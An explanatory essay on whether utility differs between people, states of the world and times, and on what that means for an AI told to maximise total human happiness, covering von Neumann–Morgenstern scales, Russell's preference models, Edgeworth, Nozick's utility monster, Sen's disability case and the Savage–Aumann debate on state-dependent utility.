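# Whether utility differs between people, states and times, and what this means for an AI told to maximise human happiness

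## What utility means and what the AI is asked to add up

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person. Economists use such numbers to describe and predict choices. Utilitarians, who hold that the right act or policy is the one with the greatest total happiness, add them up across people to judge what ought to happen. An AI told to "maximise human happiness" would apply the utilitarian rule literally. For each action it could take, it would have to put a number on how well things would go for each person, add the numbers, and choose the action with the largest total.

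Written out, the total for an action *a* is

V(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ Σₛ p(s) Σₜ uᵢ(a, s, t)

The term on the far right, uᵢ(a, s, t), is the utility of person *i* at time *t* if the AI takes action *a* and the world is in state *s*. A state is a set of circumstances that the AI cannot choose and may not know in advance, such as whether person *i* falls ill. The sum over *t* adds up that person's utility over their life. The sum over *s* averages across the possible states, counting each in proportion to its probability p(s). The outermost sum adds across people, after multiplying each person's utility by their weight, wᵢ.

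Utility in this formula can vary in three ways. It can vary with the person, *i*, because Ana loves opera and Ben does not; this is called heterogeneity. It can be state-dependent, varying with *s*, because a ramp at the library door is worth more to Ana if she has broken her leg. It can also be time-dependent, varying with *t*, because Ben may enjoy quiet evenings at sixty that bored him at twenty. The formula compares one person's utility with another's only through the weights wᵢ, since everything to the right of wᵢ concerns one person at a time. Leaving the weights out still compares people, because it sets every weight to 1, which makes sense only if everyone's utility is already in the same units.

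### Felt happiness and satisfied preference

The quantity the AI should use for *u* depends on which of two meanings of "utility" its designers intend. The older meaning concerns feeling. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined utility as the property by which an object tends to produce "benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness", and treated these words as interchangeable for this purpose. On this account, something is in a person's interest when it adds to their total pleasure or reduces their total pain, and a community's interest is the sum of its members' interests. Bentham therefore already sums utility over both times and people. In an 1822 note, he preferred the name "greatest happiness principle", partly because "utility" does not suggest pleasure and pain clearly enough.

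In the later meaning, used in modern economics, utility is the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. One thing's having a higher utility than another means only that the person prefers it. The philosopher John Broome stresses in *Lessons from economics* that this definition does not imply that utility is good for the person, or pleasant. Someone may prefer a hard and mostly miserable expedition to a comfortable month at home. Economists nevertheless tend to assume that one thing is better for a person than another exactly when the person prefers it, and Broome thinks their use of "utility" in both senses encourages this assumption.

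The two can differ even when nobody has unusual tastes. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call them "experienced utility" and "decision utility", and imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful shock. The patient never remembers the shock and so is indifferent between the toasters every morning. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility, even though the one that gives the shock has lower experienced utility.

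Ordinary memory has a milder version of the same fault. Patients undergoing a colonoscopy in a Toronto hospital reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and afterwards rated the whole procedure. Their overall ratings correlated with the average of the worst moment and the final moments (0.67) but hardly at all with the procedure's length (0.03), although the length varied a good deal around a mean of 23 minutes. In a further trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer in a randomly chosen half. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, so it added to the total discomfort, yet it improved the patients' overall ratings. Kahneman and colleagues also report that people generally choose to repeat whichever episode they remember as better. An AI that inferred happiness from such choices would tend to favour the longer procedure, while an AI that added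 up the discomfort of each moment would favour the shorter one.

Adding up moments is itself an assumption. Kahneman and colleagues derive it from a set of rules for judging episodes, including that a moment counts the same whenever it occurs. Under the preference meaning, the formula may not need the sum over *t*, because a person can prefer one whole life to another without assigning a share of that preference to each day. In that case, *u* applies to the whole course of events.

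### How gambles give utility a scale

A ranking alone gives an AI very little to add. If Ana prefers a week at the beach to a week in the mountains, and either to staying at home, then the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to get more out of preferences by looking at choices between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), begin from the individual's effort to obtain a maximum of utility, and their theorem gives that phrase an exact sense. It applies to anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions:

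- The person can rank any two gambles.
- The rankings are transitive: whoever prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- For any best, middle and worst outcome, some chance mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as attractive as the middle one.
- Mixing the same third prospect, with the same probability, into two gambles does not change which of them the person prefers.

For such a person, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks all gambles in the person's order of preference. This expected value, called expected utility, is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of a gamble's possible outcomes.

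To build Ana's scale, we set the beach at 1 and home at 0. We then find the gamble between beach and home that she likes exactly as much as going to the mountains for certain. If that gamble gives a 60 per cent chance of the beach and a 40 per cent chance of home, the mountains have a utility of 0.6, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary. If the beach had been 70 and home 20, the mountains would have been 50, because each new number is the old one multiplied by 50, plus 20. Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example. These transformations preserve Ana's preferences because they change every gamble's expected utility by the same formula, so whichever gamble had the higher expected utility still has it. Other transformations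 can change the ranking. Squaring the original numbers, for example, lowers the mountains to 0.36, below the 0.5 of a coin toss between beach and home, even though Ana prefers the mountains to the toss.

The ratio between differences in utility stays the same under every permitted change of scale. On both of Ana's scales, the step from home to the mountains is one and a half times the step from the mountains to the beach (0.6 against 0.4, and 30 against 20). The economist John Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that such comparisons within one person have a plain behavioural meaning. Saying that Ana's first step is larger means that she would choose the mountains for certain over an even chance of the beach or home. But none of her choices fixes the size of her unit or the position of her zero.

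Critics doubt that the conditions of the theorem hold for real people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people cannot always weigh their values against one another. A person may then have no preference at all between two options, and no single number can represent that attitude. The paper suggests using intervals or lists of numbers instead. If this is right, some of the *u* terms in the formula are not single numbers, and the AI has a problem even when it considers only one person.

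Scholars also disagree about whether a scale built from gambles measures how well off someone is. The economist Kenneth Arrow denied it in 1951. Arrow wrote that one could just as well use the square of the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale and describe the person as maximising the expected value of the new scale's square root. Giving the original scale ethical significance, Arrow argued, would let people's "tastes … for gambling" govern the distribution of income. Harsanyi replied that the scale expresses the subjective importance people attach to their needs and interests. Broome sides with Arrow about that reply, arguing that it relies on the everyday associations of the word "utility", but thinks Harsanyi's own theorem about adding utilities supplies a better one.

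Suppose Ana dislikes risk to her own wellbeing, so that zero, one and two units of wellbeing have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1 for her, while Ben is neutral about risk and has utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Both now have zero units, and the AI can give one unit to one of them. If it maximises the sum of these gamble-based utilities, it will choose Ana, because her utility would rise by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.5. She would get the unit because of her attitude to risk, since the benefit is by assumption the same size for both.

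### Levels, units and a zero point

Comparisons between people are of two kinds, and a theory may need only one of them. A level comparison is about whether one person is better or worse off than another. For example, Ben, who is in hospital tonight, is worse off than Ana, who is at home. A unit comparison is about whether one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's gain or loss. Harsanyi's example is working out which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. Ana may enjoy the concert more than Ben would, even if Ben is worse off.

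A zero point is meaningful when it marks a real feature of what is being measured rather than an arbitrary starting point. For example, an afternoon that Ben finds neither pleasant nor unpleasant has a utility of zero. Kahneman and colleagues hold that felt happiness has such a point, much as temperature has a sensation of "neither hot nor cold", and that because this point is distinctive, it gives some support to comparisons between people. A utility scale built from choices between gambles has no such zero point.

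Maximising total utility over a fixed group of people requires only that units of utility be comparable between people. As Harsanyi notes, their zero points need not be comparable, because adding 100 to Ben's utility under every option adds 100 to every total and does not change their order. The zero point matters if the AI's actions affect how many people there will be, because each additional life raises the total if its utility is above zero and lowers it if its utility is below zero.

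### Ana, Ben and the size of a unit

Suppose an AI must choose between two options. Option x gives Ana a utility of 10 and Ben 0, while option y gives Ana 0 and Ben 6. The utilities represent preferences, and the AI adds them with equal weights, so it chooses x. If Ben's scale is doubled, y gives him 12 and the AI chooses y, although Ben's preferences have not changed.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Sum | Ben, scale doubled | New sum |
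|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| y | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Doubling Ben's scale makes the sum higher for y, where before it was higher for x. Ben still prefers y to x and would accept and refuse exactly the same gambles, since doubling is a positive affine transformation. The ranking reverses once the multiplier on his scale exceeds 10/6, or about 1.67. Arithmetically, doubling his scale is the same as keeping it and setting his weight to 2, so choosing the units also chooses the weights.

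The problem arises only where interests conflict. If a third option gave Ana 11 and Ben 1, both would prefer it to x, so it would beat x no matter what positive number we multiplied either person's scale by. But an AI could seldom act if it needed everyone to agree.

Whether the doubling is legitimate depends on what the numbers stand for. If 10 and 6 are amounts of felt happiness in a shared unit, doubling Ben's figure is an error, like comparing the lengths of two planks when one was measured in feet and the other in metres. If the numbers only represent preferences, 10 and 12 represent them as well as 10 and 6 do. The first reading assumes that a shared unit of happiness exists, and Bentham had doubts about that. In a passage that the economist Ken Binmore (2009) uses as an epigraph in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Bentham wrote that one man's happiness will never be another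 man's, and that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears".

### A separate preference model for each person

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a design for AI in which differences between people are central. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he sets out three principles: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, the machine is at first uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. The machine is therefore meant to satisfy preferences, not to maximise felt happiness. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) specifies these preferences as "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures", which is utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

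Behaviour is imperfect evidence of such preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational would conclude that the player wanted to lose. IEAI (2026), a research brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, notes that developers train models on preferences that people reveal or that language models generate, but that people's actions may not reflect what they desire.

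In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that machines should learn to predict which life each person would prefer, rather than have one value system installed. He says a machine could in principle learn a separate preference model for everyone on Earth, and he does not consider this a great demand, since Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. *Human-Compatible AI*, by Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, reprints the passage with a reply from Russell. Gardels had argued that no single conception of the good life suits everyone and that aligning AI must mean recognising plural beliefs and cultures. Russell answered that this is far from impossible, because an AI that maximises the sum of utilities for all of humanity "necessarily implements exactly the plurality of values you describe". He said that actions affecting only Chinese people will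 reflect their supposed communitarian values, and actions affecting only Americans will reflect their supposed individualism. Where the two conflict, he said, there will have to be trade-offs, whoever makes the choice.

The claim holds for the content of people's preferences. A sum of utilities counts whatever each person wants and imposes no view about opera or communal life. But adding utilities requires a common scale, and billions of accurate preference models, each with an arbitrary unit, do not determine a sum. Even with perfect models of Ana and Ben, the AI would not know whether to choose x or y. Two machines with identical models of every person could choose differently because their builders had fixed Ben's unit differently. The problem also arises within a single country, since Americans disagree with one another.

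Russell accepts that trade-offs need limits. He tells Gardels that if someone's religious belief requires killing another person, the victim's right to life wins every time, which limits how much weight a deeply held belief can receive. That limit is a moral judgement, and no amount of data on what each person prefers could establish it. Elsewhere, Russell lists how to compare different people's preferences among the open research problems for this kind of AI.

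## How people differ in tastes, strength of feeling and capacity for happiness

Russell wants a separate preference model for each person because people differ. Talk of "different tastes" fails to distinguish between differences in what people like, how strongly they feel and how happy they are able to be. Choices are good evidence only of the first.

People may rank the same options differently. Ana prefers opera to football, and Ben prefers the reverse. If we offer each of them a free ticket to either, their choices will be about the best evidence we could get of their rankings.

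People may also agree on a ranking but care about it to different degrees. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer a window seat to an aisle seat, and Ana would pay €50 for one while Ben would pay €5. The window seat matters more to Ana relative to money. But Ana may have more money than Ben, or get less out of spending it, so we can't tell from their offers who would mind an aisle seat more.

Finally, people may differ in how much happiness they can get from the same resources. Perhaps Ben gets half as much happiness as Ana from everything, including opera, football, window seats and money. He would still make the same choices if he felt everything twice as keenly.

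We can separate these differences by writing uᵢ(x) = kᵢvᵢ(x), where vᵢ is person *i*'s scale built from gambles, from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and kᵢ is the difference in happiness between those two outcomes. If we set aside Arrow's doubt about such scales, we could learn all of Ben's *v* from his choices, including his ranking, but nothing about his *k*, because it only sets the unit. To say that Ben cares more than Ana about something, we need both *v* and *k*.

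Evidence about *k* has to come from something other than people's choices. It could come from their reports of how happy they are, although two people may use the same number for different feelings, or from what we know about their bodies and circumstances. In *Freer than Others*, in the London Review of Books, the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses how the same meals nourish people differently, depending on their weight, age and health. A doctor can check who is undernourished, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure happiness.

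### How widely preferences vary

The Global Preference Survey, described in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018), gives an idea of how much people's preferences differ around the world. In 2012, the polling company Gallup surveyed 80,000 people, using representative samples from 76 countries that together hold about 90 per cent of the world's population. The questions covered six traits: patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, readiness to return favours, and readiness to punish unfair treatment.

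To measure patience, interviewers asked people to choose between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. They asked five times, raising or lowering the later payment after each answer to find roughly where the person was indifferent between the two. The questions on risk worked similarly, offering a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of a fixed sum or nothing. For most traits, people also rated themselves on an 11-point scale. The choices were hypothetical, but Falk and colleagues had selected the questions for how well they predicted behaviour in experiments with real stakes.

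For each trait, about four-fifths of pairs of countries had averages that differed by more than chance would easily explain. But differences between countries accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation among individuals in readiness to punish and 13.5 per cent in patience, with the other traits in between. The rest was variation among people in the same country.

Some of that remainder must be error, since careless answers make people look different from their neighbours. Falk and colleagues considered a pessimistic case in which only a third of the measured variation was real. The share between countries would then be about three times as high, or roughly 40 per cent for patience, but most of the variation would still be within countries. Knowing a person's nationality therefore helps rather little in predicting these six traits, and Russell's contrast between Chinese and American values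 is a poor guide to what an AI would need to know.

The survey mostly shows how people rank options and make trade-offs. Falk and colleagues rescaled each trait to have the same average and spread across the whole sample, so a high patience score means that someone is more willing to wait than most people, not that waiting reduces their happiness less. Risk scores also vary widely, which makes Arrow's worry about scales built from gambles more pressing.

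AI developers have often set such differences aside. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied on preferences instead. They write that current methods for training language models on preferences treat those preferences as "homogeneous and static", and that this is a widely recognised problem. Their sample ends in 2024, and they note a more recent turn towards methods that accommodate diverse values.

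### Could everyone share one utility function?

The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker thought that differences in taste were largely an illusion. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) takes its title from the Latin saying that there is no disputing about tastes. They proposed that we do not argue about tastes because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are the same for everyone.

On their account, people get utility from things they produce with goods, time and skill, such as the appreciation of music, rather than directly from what they buy. How much appreciation someone gets from an hour of listening depends on their "music capital", meaning their training and the effects of all the music they have heard. Suppose appreciation equals hours multiplied by music capital, and Ana has a music capital of 4 and Ben has 1. A two-hour opera then gives Ana 8 units of appreciation and Ben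 2. Ana goes to the opera more often because each unit takes her less time, even though both value appreciation equally.

This explanation is attractive for habits that grow with practice. Other economists had said that listening to good music strengthens the taste for it, which only restates what happens. Stigler and Becker could explain why the habit grows and predict that it would depend on education and age.

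We can always write a single utility function for everyone, U(x, θ), where x is an outcome and θ is a label for the person. When θ is "Ana", U gives the same numbers as Ana's original function, and when θ is "Ben", it gives the same numbers as Ben's. Everyone now shares U, but only because we have moved their differences into θ. The claim that people share a utility function is informative only if θ stands for something we can measure separately, such as years of musical training, and if Ben would choose as Ana does once he had the same training.

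Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and said economists should judge it by how useful it is. They called it "trivial" in one sense, because it merely tells economists to apply their standard reasoning as widely as possible. They also said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. If Ana and Ben hear the same concerts and only Ana comes to love them, we can say that she is better at building up music capital, but that difference also needs explaining.

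The Global Preference Survey provides some evidence against Stigler and Becker's claim that "no significant behavior has been illuminated by assumptions of differences in tastes". In the survey, Falk and colleagues found that more patient people were more likely to save, and that people more willing to take risks were more likely to be self-employed and to smoke. A defender of Stigler and Becker could reply that some people chose the earlier payment because they were short of money, since the survey matched the sums to typical incomes in each country, not to each person's income. That may be partly right, but a person's country, age, gender and self-rated ability at mathematics together explained only 11 to 17 per cent of the variation in each trait. Some of the rest is error, but a defender would need to find other circumstances that explain much of it.

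For an AI that adds up utilities, Stigler and Becker's thesis mostly renames the problem. If there is one opera ticket, Ana will appreciate it more tonight whether we call her advantage a taste or a skill. A shared utility function also doesn't provide a shared unit of happiness, because Stigler and Becker meant the function only to explain behaviour.

### Edgeworth on capacity for pleasure

In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the economist Francis Edgeworth worked out what a utilitarian should do if some people get more happiness than others from nearly everything. He said that one person has a greater capacity for happiness than another if they get more pleasure from the same means, chiefly wealth, and also more additional pleasure from the same increase in means. He noticed that a person could have one of these advantages without the other. Someone might be very happy with little and gain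 almost nothing from having more. Only the second advantage matters for dividing up a fixed amount of wealth.

Edgeworth imagines handing out wealth a little at a time. Everyone starts with just enough to reach the zero point of happiness. The first increment goes to one of the people with the highest capacity for happiness, because they will gain the most from it. The next goes to another person with that capacity, because each increment a person receives adds less pleasure than the one before. Eventually, these people have so much that those with the next-highest capacity would gain more from an increment, and they begin to receive a share. People of equal capacity end up with equal wealth, and people of greater capacity end up with more.

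How much more a person with greater capacity for pleasure should get depends on how quickly the extra pleasure falls off. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (Baccini, 2025) sets out the formula Edgeworth used in an 1877 book. A person's pleasure is k[f(y) − f(β)], where *k* is their capacity, *y* is what they receive, β is the threshold below which they feel no pleasure, and *f* is a curve that rises ever more slowly. Someone with twice the capacity should get twice as much if *f* is a logarithm, and four times as much if it is a square root.

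Edgeworth held that capacity for happiness rises with evolution, and he used "supposed differences of capacity" to justify the privileges of birth, talent and the male sex on utilitarian grounds. He suggested that people with more capacity might have extra votes and that people below a certain level should ideally have no children, though such rules would need modifying in practice. Baccini argues that this hierarchy was part of Edgeworth's system from the start. In 1877, Edgeworth had introduced unequal capacities by comparing humans with a famous gorilla, Mr. Pongo, whom no sound utilitarian had ever meant "to count for one". According to Baccini, this comparison between species made it seem natural to rank people in the same way.

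Edgeworth had almost no evidence for his ranking. He relied on other writers' opinions about evolution and the higher pleasures, and he appealed to "what is known about heredity" to dismiss the objection that differences in capacity come from education. A larger *k* has the same effect on the sum as a larger weight, so anyone who wants an AI to favour a group only has to claim that its members feel more.

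Utilitarians can reject Edgeworth's social conclusions and still aim to maximise total happiness. If an AI has no evidence about whether Ana or Ben has the greater capacity, it should expect the same *k* for both. Leaving out the constant thresholds, the expected total is then *k* multiplied by f(y_Ana) + f(y_Ben), which an equal division maximises. Edgeworth drew a different lesson from ignorance, writing that until there was a scientific measure of pleasure, people should be very cautious in applying the principle that every man and woman counts for one. But he accepted that in a famine, equal division is best even between people of unequal capacity, because extreme deprivation is so painful that no refined pleasure could make up for it.

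These replies do not help if the AI has good evidence that people differ. A severely depressed person may take little pleasure in things that others enjoy. If more money would do little for that person's happiness, an AI maximising total happiness has a reason to give the money to someone else. A utilitarian can answer that effective treatment might help that person so much that it would be a better use of resources than giving cash to anyone. If no treatment works, the utilitarian has to either accept that the money should go to someone else or give more weight to people who are badly off.

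### The utility monster

In Edgeworth's scheme, the people most capable of happiness never receive everything, because their gains shrink as they receive more. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a case without that limit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His "utility monster" gains enormously more from every sacrifice than other people lose, no matter how much it already has. Utilitarianism then seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

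A common reply, made by the philosopher Derek Parfit in 1984, is that we cannot really imagine a utility monster. Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* develops this reply. There may be an upper limit to how well a single life can go. If so, we may be picturing a creature that is already well off and would become only slightly happier by eating us. Feeding everyone to it would then reduce total happiness, so utilitarians can condemn doing so too.

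Chappell then changes the example so that the monster begins in terrible pain and suffers at every moment of an extremely long life. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of agony. Chappell thinks it plausible that we should give this monster every resource that nobody yet owns. He concludes that it is not absurd in itself for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's combined. He grants that it is much less obvious that we should give up what we already own, or our lives, to relieve the monster, but he is willing to defend that too.

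Chappell suggests that people who still object to Nozick's happy monster may believe that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. This view explains why the suffering monster has a stronger claim than the happy one, but it departs from simply adding up benefits.

The first reply relies heavily on an upper limit on happiness, and an AI that adds up happiness moment by moment has no such limit. If every good year adds the same amount, a being that lives long enough will exceed any given total. Chappell denies that years add up in this way. He points out that it would seem irrational to give up fifty more good years for a gamble with equal chances of a hundred more and immediate death, which suggests that a hundred years are not twice as good as fifty. To use this reply, the AI's designers would have to abandon the simple sum over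 time that Kahneman and colleagues defend.

### Sen's disabled person

Maximising total utility can favour people who are already better off. In *Equality of What?* (1979), the economist Amartya Sen imagines a disabled person who gets half as much utility as another person from any given income. A utilitarian dividing a fixed income between them would give the disabled person less. That person would then be worse off both because of the disability and because of the smaller income.

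Suppose Ana is the disabled person and gets a utility of √y from an income of *y*, while Ben gets 2√y. They have €100 to share.

| Ana's income | Ben's income | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €50 | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| €20 | €80 | 4.5 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| €80 | €20 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.9 |

The total is highest when Ana gets €20. Making the two equally well off would mean giving her €80, which would lower the total by about a fifth. Sen's earlier paper *Rawls Versus Bentham* turns the objection into a rule, the Weak Equity Axiom, under which someone who is more deprived in other respects should not also receive less income. The paper proves that the utilitarian rule sometimes violates this axiom.

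One utilitarian reply is that the division still treats both people's interests equally. At €20 and €80, an extra euro would add as much to Ana's utility as to Ben's, and the AI gives each unit of utility the same weight, whoever receives it. Moving money from Ben to Ana would lower his utility by more than it raised hers. The defence is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that Ana's lower wellbeing gives her a stronger claim.

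Another reply is that disability often works differently. Argenziano and Gilboa describe two professors who would both like a reserved parking space, one of whom uses a wheelchair. The space may well do more for the wheelchair user, and if so a utilitarian would give it to him. Money can also do more for a disabled person. Suppose Ana and Ben would get the same utility from the same income, except that Ana must first spend €20 on equipment and care. Total utility is then highest when Ana gets €60 and Ben €40, which leaves each of them with €40 for everything else. If the disability instead lowers Ana's utility by a fixed amount at every income, an extra euro does as much for her as for Ben, and an equal division is best.

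So the same disability could justify giving Ana €20, €50 or €60, depending on how it affects her. An AI might learn about what the equipment costs from how Ana spends her money. But her preferences would be the same whether her disability halved her utility or lowered it by a fixed amount, so the AI could not work out whether to give her €20 or €50, even from a perfect model of her preferences.

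## When the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world

To divide money between Ana and Ben, an AI needed to know whether Ana's disability halved her utility or lowered it by a fixed amount. The same question arises when one person's circumstances change. Ana may be well this year and ill the next, and an AI that manages her savings has to compare how much the same money would raise her utility in each year.

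In the formula for the total, uᵢ(a, s, t) can vary with the state *s* because the state changes what an action leads to, or because it changes the value of a given outcome. If Ana takes an umbrella, she stays dry in the rain, but in sunshine she only has something to carry. The outcomes differ, though she may value being dry equally in both states. Utility is state-dependent only if the value of the same outcome changes. For example, a hundred euros buys the same things whether Ana is well or ill, but she may get less out of them when she is ill. If uₛ(x) is the utility of outcome *x* in state *s*, utility is state-independent when uₛ is the same function in every state, and state-dependent otherwise.

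Whether an outcome's value varies with the state of the world depends on how we describe the outcome. The value to Ana of "the library has a ramp" depends on whether she has broken her leg, but the value to her of "Ana gets into the library" may not.

Marginal utility is the extra utility a person gets from a little more spending. An AI has a reason to move money between Ana's healthy years and her ill ones only if her marginal utility differs between them. It would differ if illness halved her utility, but not if illness lowered it by a fixed amount.

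### Savage's theorem and Aumann's letter

Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility with gambles whose probabilities were known. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to infer both a person's utilities and the probabilities they assign to events from their choices. If Ana prefers a ticket that pays €100 for rain tomorrow to one that pays €100 for dry weather, she presumably thinks rain is more likely.

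This inference assumes that €100 is worth as much to her when it rains as when it is dry. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, identifies two of Savage's conditions that are meant to ensure this. The first is that someone who prefers one outcome to another still prefers it given any event that matters to their choices. The second is that the size of the prize does not affect which of two events they would rather bet on.

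The mathematician Robert Aumann objected in a letter to Savage, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. His example was a man whose wife is gravely ill. In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her, and we want to use his bets to learn how likely he thinks it is to succeed. If she lives, *x* dollars have a utility of *x* for him. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change that.

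| If his wife dies, Mr Smith | Utility of $x if she dies | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|---|
| becomes more cautious | √x | Different beliefs for different prizes |
| gives up worldly things and wants less money | −x | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| no longer cares about anything | the same for every x | Her death has a probability of zero |
| enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | The operation has a two-thirds chance of success |

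In the first case, Mr Smith thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die. For a prize of $100, he would still rather bet on an event that has a one-in-ten chance and can happen only if she lives than bet on her death. For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death. This breaks Savage's condition about prizes, and the second case breaks his condition about preferences. In both cases, an observer could tell that something was wrong. The last two cases satisfy all of Savage's conditions. Mr Smith again thinks his wife is equally likely to live or die, but he bets as a man with different beliefs and no wife in hospital would.

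Savage replied that the example misdescribed the outcomes. Mr Smith would receive either $50 with his wife alive or $50 with his wife dead, and these differ as much as being wet and being dry. Baccelli objects that Savage's method would then require preferences about impossible options, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. The reply also rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although economists who study insurance use the idea without difficulty. Savage admitted that the problem was serious, but told Aumann, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas, 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*).

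### Why choices do not separate belief from value

Suppose Ana thinks she is as likely to fall ill next year as to stay well, and money is worth the same to her in both states. On a rival account, she assigns a probability of 0.8 to staying well and 0.2 to falling ill, and her utility scale is multiplied by 0.625 when she is well and by 2.5 when she is ill.

| State | First account | Rival account |
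|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 |
| Ill | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 |

Ana's choices depend only on the product of probability and utility in each state, and these products are the same on both accounts. Every bet or insurance policy therefore has the same expected utility on both, so no choice she makes could show which account is true. But on the rival account, Ana thinks illness is much less likely, and a given sum is worth four times as much to her when she is ill as when she is well.

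Infinitely many combinations of probabilities and utilities fit the same choices. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains that we can replace a person's probabilities p(s) with any others, q(s), provided none is zero, if we also multiply the utility scale in each state by p(s)/q(s). Every option then keeps the same expected utility. Savage's theorem yields a single set of probabilities only because it uses the same utility scale in every state, and a person's choices cannot show whether that is right.

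In a 2023 draft of the same paper, Tsakas gives the example of a paralysed man whose wife does not know whether he will recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. With the policy, she would lose $10,000 if he recovered and gain $90,000 if he did not. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 10 per cent chance of staying paralysed. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. If it is worth twice as much to her in that case, she must think the chance of him staying paralysed is about 18 per cent, and if it is worth six times as much, 40 per cent.

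Some theorists have regarded the problem as harmless because either account predicts the same choices. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, answers that people often want to know someone's beliefs for reasons other than predicting that person's choices. An investor may ask a property expert about future house prices to decide what to buy, without caring what the expert will buy.

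Which account is true also matters for an AI that makes its own forecasts. Suppose medical records show that Ana's chance of falling ill is 0.2, and she is considering a policy that costs her €100 if she stays well and pays her €200 if she falls ill. Suppose also that utility rises in proportion to money for such small sums. If Ana values money equally in both states, she has overestimated her risk. The policy's expected utility is 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100 = −40, so the AI should advise against it. If the rival account is true, her forecast was right and money is worth more to her when she is ill. The policy's expected utility is then 0.2 × 2.5 × 200 − 0.8 × 0.625 × 100 = 50, so the AI should recommend it. Ana would buy the policy in either case, so the AI cannot learn from her purchase whether to correct her. It would face this problem with each member of a group whose beliefs differ.

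### Other evidence about beliefs

The economist Jacques Drèze proposed studying people who can influence which state comes about. Such influence usually makes beliefs harder to infer, since an archer who will win $100 by missing the target may miss on purpose. But it can also rule out rival accounts. Suppose a free pill would raise Ana's chance of staying well from 0.5 to 0.6, and she takes it unless she has bet heavily on falling ill. Her choices then reflect two sets of probabilities, one with the pill and one without. To match her choices when she takes the pill, the rival account would need probabilities of 0.6/0.625 = 0.96 for staying well and 0.4/2.5 = 0.16 for falling ill. These add up to 1.12, so the rival account is false.

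Baccelli shows that with two states, two different sets of probabilities are enough, and more states require more sets. The method assumes that influencing the state is no burden to the person, or an equal burden whatever they do, and that the value of money in a state does not depend on which option they chose. It does not work for Mr Smith, because he has no influence over the operation.

In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler instead add a second set of preferences. We would ask Mr Smith to compare lotteries whose prizes include the state, such as an even chance of "$100 and the operation has succeeded" or "$0 and the operation has failed". We state the probabilities, so his answers depend on his utilities and not on his own beliefs about the operation. We can then use these utilities to work out his probabilities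 from his ordinary bets. The method works only if he ranks the prizes within each state the same way in both sets of preferences. It also cannot find the probability of a state in which he would be indifferent between all prizes.

These preferences are not choices, since nobody can offer Mr Smith a lottery over whether his wife lives. Baccelli argued in 2017 that we have to go beyond choices to fully solve the problem for someone who cannot influence the state. The 2019 paper qualifies this for people who consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by whichever set makes it look worst. Like people who can influence the state, they use different probabilities for different options, so their choices can sometimes reveal their beliefs. The 2017 conclusion still holds for people who maximise expected utility.

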